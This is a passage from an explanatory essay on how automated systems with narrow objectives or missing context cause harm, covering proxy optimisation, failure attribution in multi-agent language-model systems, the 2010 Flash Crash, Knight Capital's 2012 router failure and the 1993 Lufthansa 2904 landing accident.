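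The theorem no longer guarantees disaster if the unmentioned attributes cannot fall below a tolerable level, if the machine stops early, or if somebody changes the proxy while it runs. A valve that shut off the sprinkler's supply when the well was half empty would limit the loss to half the water. Regular updates to the proxy can also guarantee improvement, but only if each new proxy covers the attributes that matter most at that moment, the machine wastes no resources, and it changes the world slowly compared with the updates. If the machine might waste resources, the policy with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately.

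Such a machine would drive down diversity and well-being even if it measured them perfectly, just as the sprinkler drains the well even though its gauge works. By contrast, a sprinkler that lacks data on weddings has no tendency to water during them. It soaks guests only when a wedding coincides with dry grass, so the expected harm depends on how common such coincidences are and how much they matter. Greater skill at optimising the score needn't make this harm worse.

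In one important case, the harm from missing knowledge also grows with optimisation. Wang and colleagues point out that a planner searching many actions for the best predicted result tends to choose actions whose results its model overestimates. Strong optimisation can therefore select for errors in the planner's own world model.

Fixing an objective can also require knowledge. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that improving a proxy also improves the person's utility if the proxy otherwise matches that utility and the machine holds constant every attribute the proxy leaves out. But to hold those attributes constant, the machine must be able to detect changes in things nobody has listed, and they expect this to remain difficult.

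### When the tests give no single answer

Suppose a bug makes the sprinkler program register damp soil as dry on the day of the unlisted wedding, and the guests get wet. Correct code would have kept the sprinkler off because the grass needed no water. A calendar entry would also have kept it off. The harm therefore depended on both defects, and neither can be singled out as the cause.

In another case, the grass is dry, the score has no penalty for soaking people, and the calendar is empty. Entering the wedding alone would change nothing, because soaking the guests wouldn't lower the score. Adding the penalty alone would change nothing either, because the program would still treat the lawn as empty. Only making both repairs would keep the guests dry. An investigator who tests one repair at a time will wrongly rule out both faults, so she has to test combinations as well. The earliest-corruption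 rule doesn't help much here, because taken literally it picks out the calendar, since data come before evaluation, and fixing the calendar alone would not have worked.

Safety engineers generally accept that a failure can have several causes. ISO uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for a weakness that leads to hazardous behaviour only when combined with weaknesses elsewhere. Wang and colleagues leave the cause unresolved, or name several candidates, when they can't identify the first error from the evidence. Leveson rejects the idea of a root cause. In her model, accidents result from an inadequate structure of controls, to which managers and regulators usually contribute as well as machines.

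Research on AI agents more often looks for a single cause of failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied groups of language-model agents that take turns working on a task. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have made the group succeed, and if there are several, they blame the earliest. Three experts applied this definition to failure logs from 127 such systems and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

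The definition is looser than a strict repair test because, after correcting one step, Zhang and colleagues also adjust the later steps "to ensure correctness". If a second, independent mistake would have ruined the task anyway, the adjustment can remove it too. The first mistake then looks decisive, even though the task needed two repairs.

Other methods break ties differently. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) favours the step that introduced an error over those that carried it forward. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) also looks for the earliest corruption, but its tie-break favours the first point that blocked recovery. *DeFA* (2026) checks whether a correct alternative was feasible at each step, then compares how directly the remaining candidates explain the failure. These rules are reasonable ways to assign responsibility,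 but if either of two repairs would have worked, choosing one by tie-break does not make it the only cause.

All these methods can also rest on a judge's opinion of what would have happened. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that researchers should instead restore the agent's situation partway through a task, change only the suspected part of its history, and let it continue. A label based on a finished transcript, they point out, can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. In a similar experiment they cite, coding agents worked through a series of bugs. They fixed 58.9% when they started each one from a correct copy of the software, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

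Holding everything else fixed is difficult even inside a computer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points, restored five copies of each, and continued every copy with the same scripted actions. The copies always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when the tools failed 20% of the time. A sequence of random numbers determined when a tool would fail, and the saved files didn't record the position in that sequence. Restoring the position removed every difference. The final results had matched even when the runs diverged, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

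After a market crash or an air accident, investigators can sometimes rerun the software, but they can't replay the reactions of the traders or pilots. Much of the repair test is therefore a thought experiment, and it is only as reliable as the evidence about how those people would have behaved.

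## The 2010 Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, Waddell & Reed, a Kansas mutual fund company, sold 75,000 E-mini futures, which follow the S&P 500 index and were worth about $55,000 each. Regulators did not name the seller, but Reuters' *Single U.S. trade helped spark May's flash crash* (2010) identified it from internal documents of CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. Soon after the sale began, the Dow Jones average of leading US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then regained nearly all of them within a quarter of an hour, though no news explained either movement.

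### Minute by minute

Investors feared that a European government would default, and the Dow was already down about 2.5% by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time. The value of standing orders to buy E-minis had also fallen, from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official findings.

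At 2:32, Waddell & Reed's program began to sell futures contracts. The company wanted gains on the futures to offset losses on the shares it owned if the market fell further. It had carried out one other sale of at least this size in the previous year. According to the regulators' account, quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010), that sale combined manual orders with several programs that took price, time and volume into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, whereas on May 6 a single program sold the same number in about 20 minutes.

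The first buyers were probably intermediaries, including high-frequency traders, which are firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly all day and hold very little at any moment. Arbitrageurs also bought the futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. High-frequency traders accumulated about 3,300 contracts, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. The futures fell about 3% in those three minutes. Trading volume was rising, so Waddell & Reed's program sold faster.

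Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. They were largely passing the same contracts back and forth. The price fell another 1.7%. By 2:45:28, standing buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, or $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At that moment the exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, so one sale can trigger the next. The software halts trading if such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and that an auction then set a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to rise.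 Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 as the price recovered and finished at 2:51.

Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many firms' trading systems had shut down automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to switch them back on. With so few buyers left, some sell orders could be filled only at "stub quotes", prices far from the market that market makers post to satisfy a rule requiring them always to quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening but let many others at poor prices stand.

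### Why volume was a bad measure

The program's designers used trading volume as a stand-in for liquidity, the amount a trader can sell without moving the price much. This works on most days because a busy market usually has many buyers. The approach also keeps a large seller inconspicuous, since their orders remain a small share of the total.

But a contract adds to volume every time it changes hands. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 net. A program strictly following the 9% rule would sell about 2,430 more contracts over the next minute because of that trading.

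The rule also did not limit how fast the program could sell. Figures from Kirilenko and colleagues imply that an average of about 5,900 contracts traded per minute over the previous three days. At that rate, a program selling 9% of volume would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. On May 6 the program sold them about seven times as fast, on an afternoon when less than half of the morning's buy orders remained.

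Marron reads the official account as a case of positive feedback, in which the program's own sales raised the volume that set its rate. An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose other people's unrelated trading is V contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells causes c contracts of trading. The sale itself counts as one, and if the buyer sells the contract on and it changes hands four times more, c is 5. Total volume is then V + cS, where S is the program's sales per minute. The program sells 9% of this total, so S = 0.09(V + cS), which rearranges to

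S = 0.09V / (1 − 0.09c)

With V at 10,000 contracts, the program settles at these rates:

| c | Sales per minute | Increase over 9% of V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 989 | 10% |
| 5 | 1,636 | 82% |
| 10 | 9,000 | 900% |

Because the program uses the previous minute's volume, it takes a few minutes to reach these rates. At c = 5 it sells 900 contracts in the first minute, then 1,305, 1,487 and 1,569. If c is above about 11.1, sales keep rising without levelling off until the program has nothing left to sell.

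Subtracting the program's own sales from the volume would weaken the loop but not break it. At c = 5 this lowers the increase only from 82% to 56%, because the program would still count the four later trades as unrelated to its own sales. To exclude them, it would need a model of how other traders respond to its sales. Nobody knows what c was on May 6, since a falling market attracts trading anyway, and the loop may have been weaker than in this example.

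### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, including which accounts bought and sold. More than 15,000 accounts traded. Nobody in this market has an official duty to act as a middleman, so the economists identified middlemen by their behaviour. To qualify, an account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the first three days, end each day with a position averaging no more than 5% of its volume, and keep its minute-by-minute holdings close to that final position. The economists called the 16 busiest "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, about 190 on an average day, "Market Makers".

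Among the remaining accounts, those that traded at least 10 contracts in a day and whose net buying or selling was at least 15% of their volume that day counted as "fundamental" buyers or sellers, typically institutions with longer horizons. The middlemen kept their labels from the first three days, so the method did not assume that they behaved normally during the crash.

The combined holdings of High Frequency Traders and Market Makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. High Frequency Traders held at most about 4,000 and Market Makers about 1,500. A sale of 75,000 contracts was therefore far more than they were willing to hold, and most of the excess went to traders who could offset it by selling shares.

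The study then compared each group's second-by-second changes in holdings with price changes in the same second and the 20 seconds before. The relationship changed for Market Makers during the crash, but for High Frequency Traders only one of the many coefficients differed significantly while prices fell. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion, because prices and holdings affect each other. A modest change could also go undetected in a few minutes of data. Still, the busiest programs in the market seem to have traded during the crash much as they had on the quiet days before it.

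On those quiet days, High Frequency Traders had mostly traded on what would happen within seconds. Just before the lowest selling price rose, they made 58% of the purchases that used up the remaining offers at the old price, compared with their usual share of 34%. After the rise, their share fell to 15%. This pattern fits a strategy of buying from slower traders who haven't yet updated their prices. A firm using that strategy profits from a good model of the next second and has little reason to model what will be left of the market in ten minutes.

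### Rival explanations

Waddell & Reed denied causing the crash. It told its advisers in a letter that an internal review had found "no evidence to suggest that our trades disrupted the market" (Gillam, *Waddell & Reed says not cause of May 6 flash crash*). It also told CNNMoney (2010) that perhaps 250 other investors had traded the same contract. CME Group defended the sale as legitimate and in line with market practice. In a reply reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the orders made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of volume while they were executing.

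Those percentages understate the sale because they compare it with trading volume, the same poor measure the program used. Most of the volume came from traders who soon reversed their positions. Fundamental sellers sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts up to 2:45, and Waddell & Reed sold 35,000 of them, or about 44%.

The data firm Nanex made a more specific objection. Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* reported that Nanex obtained records of the trades and concluded that they were not near the point where the crash began and were "practically absent during the torrential sell-off". Nanex's founder, Eric Hunsader, also said in The Trade's *Mixed signals on 6 May* that the program did take price into account. He blamed high-frequency traders, who in his view dumped contracts as fast as they could at any price. The program's ownership was also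 in doubt. ai-CIO's *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* cited sources who said it belonged to the broker, Barclays Capital.

The economist Albert Menkveld later examined the seller's own data, and his conclusions, quoted in Themis Trading's *Who Really Did Cause The Flash Crash?* (2013), support part of Nanex's case. He concluded that the sales did not directly cause any of the steep falls before the pause, and that the seller, while aiming for a share of volume, timed orders to benefit from brief price rises. So "without regard to price" is probably too strong. But waiting a moment for a slightly better price is very different from slowing down because the market is collapsing, and the program still finished within 20 minutes.

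Menkveld also found that other traders sold heavily about 300 milliseconds after the seller's trades, as the price dropped sharply. A sale that doesn't move the price much itself can still contribute to a crash if other traders sell in response. He thought the evidence pointed to an interaction among traders, with no single culprit.

*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale about Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) proposes a mechanism for this interaction. Arbitrageurs normally connect a seller in one market to buyers in others by buying where she sells and quickly reselling elsewhere. If they stop, Menkveld (2017) explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, "a large seller only meets local buyers". Prices that normally match then drift apart. On May 6, this divergence appeared seconds before the collapse, both between the E-mini and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index,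 and between exchanges trading the same share. The shares whose prices diverged earliest also crashed earliest.

When the price gap was widest, E-minis were on sale for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. Waddell & Reed's program sold most of its contracts after arbitrage between the two broke down, at an extra cost of $98.6 million to $229.8 million, according to Yueshen's account in *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge). That is between 2.4% and 5.6% of the value of the sale. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, and it does not settle why the arbitrageurs stopped. The seller's orders may have helped drive them away.

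In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. They alleged that his program ran for more than two hours on the day of the crash and put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini (CFTC, 2015). According to Hedgeweek's summary of the later court order, his orders made up 20% to 29% of the entire sell side. His program modified them more than 81,000 times that day, and only 81 contracts traded. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016). In the civil case, he admitted to manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including May 6 (CFTC, 2016).

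Although Sarao was guilty, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin think the crash would probably have happened without him. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016), they write that the unsettled market and the size and manner of Waddell & Reed's sale are enough to explain it. They reconstructed the full list of standing orders, millisecond by millisecond, and found that sell orders piled up in the hour before the crash only at prices far from the current one, where Sarao placed his. On a range of sample days, imbalances between buy and sell orders that far away had almost no relationship to later price movements. Sarao's program also cancelled its orders at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. The researchers can't rule out the possibility that some trading programs reacted to distant orders.

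FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* adds that Sarao spoofed thousands of times over several years, and concludes that his conduct on May 6 was habitual and did not cause the crash. But a habitual act can still do harm when conditions change. Waddell & Reed had also sold futures for decades, including at least one sale of this size, without a crash, and much of the case against its selling program depends on conditions having been different on May 6.

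Aldrich and his co-authors also question the role of the five-second pause, which regulators credited with giving traders time to reassess. Public reports of SPY trades began to lag at about the time the crash started, and the delay grew. Once it reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The labels appeared shortly after the pause, so either could have helped. The delay might equally have been a result of the rush of trading, and the regulators did not consider data delays a primary cause of the crash. The evidence that the pause helped comes from a single crash and rests mostly on timing and a plausible mechanism.

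### Applying the repair tests

None of these accounts identifies a coding error in the selling program. If it was designed to sell about 9% of recent volume, it did so. The Trade speculated that somebody had switched off a price setting in the program, which would have been a human decision rather than a bug.

Separating a wrong objective from missing context is harder. Waddell & Reed presumably wanted its hedge at a reasonable cost, but its target of 9% of volume did not account for cost. If the firm had only added a penalty for selling at bad prices, the program could not have calculated it, because on the regulators' account it responded only to volume. If the program had instead received every price and standing order but kept its old target, it would still have sold 9% of volume. Slowing it down would have required both changes. The sprinkler similarly had neither a penalty for soaking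 people nor the wedding in its calendar.

But the program, like the anti-theft device, followed a fixed rule, so the test can be applied to its designers' purpose instead. On this reading the cause is missing context, because the designers wanted a cheap hedge and would surely have made the program sell more slowly if it could have measured how many buyers were left. For example, a program that limited its sales to 9% of the standing buy orders would have offered fewer than 95 contracts at 2:45:28.

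The missing information was easy to get, however, because the exchange publishes prices and the nearest standing orders to everyone in real time. Waddell & Reed had previously used programs that took account of price, but somebody chose a rule for this sale that ignored price. Alison Crosthwait of the broker Instinet noted in The Trade that a price limit gives users of such programs an important layer of protection. A limit would have worked here even if the program had no information about why the price was falling.

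Standing orders are an imperfect measure too. Traders can cancel them instantly, and Sarao placed his to deceive. A seller's program that relied on standing orders could treat false buying orders as real demand. Combining several measures would help, but the program would still lack the most useful information, which is how other programs would respond to its sales.

### Whether one program can be to blame

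Up to 2:45, fundamental sellers sold a net 80,000 contracts and fundamental buyers bought a net 50,000. Without Waddell & Reed's 35,000, the sellers' total would have been 45,000, less than the buyers bought. But removing any other 35,000 contracts of selling would have the same effect, and some of the buyers probably came only because prices had fallen. The figures support the view that the market couldn't absorb this much selling so quickly, but they don't show that Waddell & Reed's program in particular was decisive.

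Many other systems acted on narrow models that afternoon. High-frequency trading programs kept their holdings small, which protected each firm but meant that they would resell whatever they bought. Stop orders sold shares because a price had fallen, whether or not that price still reflected the shares' value. Stub quotes were standing offers to buy shares at a cent. Each was harmless on an ordinary day, and none alone could have driven Accenture's share price to one cent.

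People lacked context as well. According to the regulators' findings in FOW, some traders whose systems had shut down "feared the occurrence of a cataclysmic event" that they hadn't yet heard about. There was no such event. More of them might have stayed and bought if they had known that a mutual fund was hedging and would finish by 2:51. But the exchange keeps traders' identities secret, with some reason, since others could profit by selling ahead of a large order they knew was coming.

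The program's narrow model explains Waddell & Reed's loss well, since the firm lost perhaps $100 million or more by selling into a market with few buyers, but it explains less about the wider crash. If this one seller had been better informed, the collapse might not have happened that day, but the other programs would still have been set to respond the same way to the next large order. The relevant fact was that buyers were disappearing across several markets while volume rose. This concerned all the traders together, and no trader's program had to represent it to do its own job.

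The exchange could see all the orders in its own market, but its software could not determine why buyers were disappearing either. The software only had authority to pause trading, however, so a mistaken pause would have delayed trades by five seconds. In June 2010, US stock exchanges also began pausing trading in individual shares for five minutes after a 10% move.

### Later crashes

Similar events have followed. Share prices dropped briefly in April 2013 after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. US government bonds had a flash event on October 15, 2014, and the British pound had one on October 7, 2016.

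On October 10, 2025, a wave of automatic selling hit cryptocurrencies after President Trump announced a new 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Many traders had bet with borrowed money. When losses on such a bet reach a set limit, the exchange's software closes it by selling the trader's holdings at whatever price it can get, which lowers the price and pushes the next trader over the limit. Exchanges closed about $19 billion of these bets within a day. Each forced sale protected the exchange from one customer's losses, but the rule that triggered it didn't account for how many other customers were about to reach their limits.

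## Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss

Knight Capital, a brokerage in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs traded billions of dollars' worth of shares that neither the firm nor its customers wanted. Forty-five minutes of this trading cost Knight more than $460 million.

Most of what the public knows about the loss comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

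### How the router lost count

Knight's router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm's trading system. A parent order might be a customer's request to buy 300 shares. The router split each parent order into "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues where shares were available.

An old function called Power Peg had once done part of this work. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. As child orders were filled, a counter added up the shares and stopped Power Peg when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. Knight didn't retest Power Peg, so nobody noticed that it could no longer stop. For a 300-share order sent 100 shares at a time, the original version would have stopped after three child orders, but the altered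 version would keep sending them in rapid succession.

In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders, due to start on August 1. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had formerly switched Power Peg on, so that "yes" would now run the new code. Staff installed this code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, where "yes" would still switch on Power Peg. Knight had no procedure that required a second person to check the installation.

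After the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers handled orders correctly, but the eighth sent child orders continuously. Power Peg turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with an unwanted $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back.

The trades also moved prices against Knight. In 37 of the stocks, they made up more than half of all volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Wizzard Software rose from $3.50 at the previous close to above $14, the Associated Press (2012) reported. Knight then hurried to reduce its positions and sold some at low prices, according to INSEAD Knowledge. The trading losses came to $457.6 million, and related costs raised the total to $461.1 million, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as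 Knight Releases Q3 Results*. Knight raised $400 million by issuing new shares on August 6 (Knight Capital, 2012), and the following July it combined with a competitor, GETCO.

### Information that never reached the router

Another part of Knight's order-handling system had recorded that the 212 parent orders were complete, which meant that every further child order was wrong. The SEC found that this information "was not communicated to SMARS".

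Knight also had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. Its customer interface, its order management system and its system for filling orders internally all screened for erroneous orders before they reached the router. These systems correctly let the 212 orders through, because those orders contained no errors. The router capped how far an order's price could be from the best available quote, but the cap didn't apply to orders that, like these, arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

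The unwanted positions accumulated in Knight's "33 Account", which temporarily held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an unfilled customer order. Knight had set a gross limit of $2 million on the account, counting both purchases and short sales. But no software connected this limit to the router, so staff had to remember the figure and compare it with a monitoring screen that displayed positions without their limits, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the account filling up when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly work out where the positions were coming from because the account held positions from several sources.

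An earlier sign of the problem had appeared at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending emails to a group of Knight's staff. The 97 emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A separate batch of orders, meant for trading before the opening, had triggered them. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody used them later to diagnose the problem.

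While the router was still trading, staff looked for the fault and, in one attempt to fix it, removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders that reached those servers with the flag set to "yes" then activated Power Peg there as well. The staff may have suspected the new code because it was the latest change. Like the router, they lacked information about what the flag would do once that code was gone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists automated rollback, a return to the previous version of the software, among the controls that Knight lacked. Automatically rolling back the router alone would have activated Power Peg in the same way, only faster. A safe rollback would also have had to clear the flag from incoming orders.

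### What a working limit would have done

Knight's long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion. They grew by an average of about $2.46 million a second over 45 minutes. At that rate, the 33 Account would have reached its $2 million limit in 0.8 seconds.

Reaching the limit probably took somewhat longer, because the attempted fix spread the failure to more servers, so the early rate was likely below average. If all eight servers traded equally fast and were faulty for almost the entire 45 minutes, the eighth server's share would have been about $0.31 million a second, enough to reach the limit in 6.5 seconds. Either way, Knight would have reached the limit before anyone watching a screen could have understood the problem.

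Knight lost about 6.9% of the value of its final positions. If a limit had stopped the router immediately and the percentage had stayed the same, the losses would have been roughly these:

| Limit on total positions | Time to reach it at the average rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
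| None | (stopped after 45 minutes) | $460 million |

The smaller losses are probably overestimates, since a smaller position would have moved prices less. An automatic cut-off at $2 million might have been too low, because the account held several kinds of positions and a false alarm would have halted a router that handled about 1% of US share trading. A limit of $500 million would still have prevented more than nine-tenths of the loss.

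### The Market Access Rule

US law already required something like this. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, and brokers had to comply fully by the end of November 2011. The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). They must have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm itself over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that appear erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

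The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, specifies that these financial controls must be automatic and act before an order reaches the market. They should count orders entered rather than trades completed, because a firm's exposure can build up quickly, although a firm may discount orders that are unlikely to result in trades. Less than two years before Knight's failure, the SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

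The SEC objected in particular to Knight's lack of controls at the point where orders left the router. This implies that a separate check between the router and the market should track the firm's total exposure. The check's model of the world can be even narrower than the router's, consisting of little more than a running total and a limit. The check can only refuse orders, so its mistakes lead to missed trades rather than unwanted ones. It also works regardless of what has gone wrong upstream, because it counts the orders about to leave.

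The rule requires brokers to keep direct and exclusive control of their financial checks. The SEC reasoned that a customer who controlled the checks on its own trading "would be policing itself". This reasoning was about companies, but it also applies to programs. Power Peg's only protection against sending too many orders was a counter in the same router that sent them, and one change to the router's code disabled the counter.

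A check also has to cover the whole firm's trading or use a lower limit. The SEC describes a broker that sets a $1 million credit limit for a customer who trades on five exchanges. If the broker checks each exchange separately, with no information about the other four, it can allow only $200,000 on each, even when the customer leaves the other allowances unused.

SEC Rule 15c3-5 was in force when Knight failed, and the firm's compliance staff had concluded that Knight satisfied it. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. In the announcement (SEC, 2013), SEC official Daniel Hawke said brokers must ask of every component "what would happen if the component malfunctions". The law firm WilmerHale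 pointed out in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule until then, so the order was a useful indication of what the rule covered.

Brokers still have trouble complying with the rule. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists firms that set unreasonable limits or relied on several separate control systems without considering the total. It recommends tracking the combined market impact of all child orders from one parent order. The SEC rule does not cover futures, as the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) confirms, so it would not have covered Waddell & Reed's sale in the Flash Crash.

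### Was it simply a bug?

By the repair test, the failure started with a bug. The unwanted trades would not have happened if the technician had updated the eighth server, or if someone had repaired Power Peg's counter after 2005. Knight's objective, to fill each customer's order once, was fine.

Even with the counter still broken, the loss would also have been prevented if the system that registered the orders as complete had passed that information to the router. The original Power Peg stopped when an order was complete, so the designers would have made the router stop too. The harm therefore depended on both the bug and the lack of a second source for the same information.

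Even with perfect code, the router would have had no information about the firm's positions and losses, because nobody had specified that it should. A linked limit would have contained the loss but, as with the sprinkler's ten-minute cut-off, that doesn't identify the cause.

The router's lack of context was arguably harmless until the code failed, which makes Knight a weak example of missing context causing a failure by itself. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* appears to treat the faulty deployment as the dominant risk. It multiplies the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure causes harm, and the size of the harm. For Knight, it puts these at 0.98, 0.9 and $500 million.

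But the 0.98 failure rate comes from dividing the $440 million that Knight first reported losing by 0.9 × $500 million. This assumes that the loss from one morning was the average result of installing software. A firm whose installations failed 98% of the time would not have lasted until 2012. The formula gives both causes equal weight, because lowering either probability lowers the expected loss in proportion. On the paper's assumed figures, better testing would reduce the expected loss to $45 million and better oversight would reduce it to about $74 million.

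An earlier loss at Knight is evidence that the 2012 failure was more than a bug. In October 2011, the firm ran a weekend disaster recovery test with artificial data. One of its trading desks mistakenly kept using this data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by changing that system and adding an item to a checklist. The SEC found that Knight did not broadly consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause. Ten months later, it failed to stop erroneous orders caused by a different error in a different system. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) likewise calls the 2012 failure "not just a coding error", partly because the software had no safeguard against abnormal trading loops.

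The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave people little time to intervene. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, apply the theory to automated markets, drawing on 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm. They think firms can avoid collapses like Knight's by looking hard for small failures and learning from them. They also warn that one firm's precautions can make the wider market less stable. The trading systems that shut themselves down during the Flash Crash may be an example, since they protected their owners but left fewer buyers in the market.

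Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an essay by a web operations engineer, objects to this way of reasoning because listing what people could have done differently doesn't explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. The SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with SEC rules, and US electronic trading has no independent accident investigator like the one for aviation. The repair test can still identify which changes would have prevented the loss, but the essay's criticism does apply to judgments about the staff. The SEC doesn't mention how many other automatic messages the recipients of the 97 emails received, so the emails may have been a less obvious warning then than they seem now. Its only explanation for why the router stayed connected to the market for 45 minutes is that Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance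 on when to disconnect it.

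## Controllers in aircraft, plants and cars

A limit on Knight's router would have been a cheap safeguard, because refusing an order usually costs only a missed trade. Machines that carry people or hold chemicals seldom have such a harmless option. Each of the five controllers in this section made things worse by doing something its designers considered cautious. One kept braking devices locked, one closed a valve, one lowered an aircraft's nose, one pulled a car over to the kerb, and one stopped to request advice.

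### Lufthansa 2904

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died.

The A320 slows down after landing using spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to remove lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Reversers redirect engine thrust forwards. Spoilers or reversers that deploy in flight can cause a crash. In 1991, a reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and the resulting crash killed all 223 people on board.

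The A320's computers locked the spoilers and reversers until there was evidence of a landing. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the conditions for unlocking them. The reversers required both main landing gear legs to be compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers required either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. The pilots couldn't override these locks.

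Earlier arrivals had reported sudden changes of wind, so the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than normal and banked slightly to the right against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The pilots thought both sides were down and tried to brake, but the left landing gear didn't register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers then began to deploy, and the wheel brakes started working about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

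The aircraft might have stopped on the runway if braking had begun nine seconds earlier, at the first touch. The commission estimated that it needed about 310 metres more runway, which implies a stopping distance of about 1,585 metres from the point where the left leg registered contact. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so from the first touch, at 170 knots instead of 154, it would have been about 1,930 metres, and the aircraft would have stopped roughly 100 metres before the end. This assumes that braking would have worked equally well at the higher speed, which is doubtful because the tyres were sliding on water.

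The landing gear switches gave accurate readings, but the computers' rule distinguished only two states, flying and landed. For nine seconds the aircraft was in between, rolling on one leg while its wings still carried much of its weight. The rule also did not factor in the remaining runway, though the aircraft was covering more than 80 metres of it per second.

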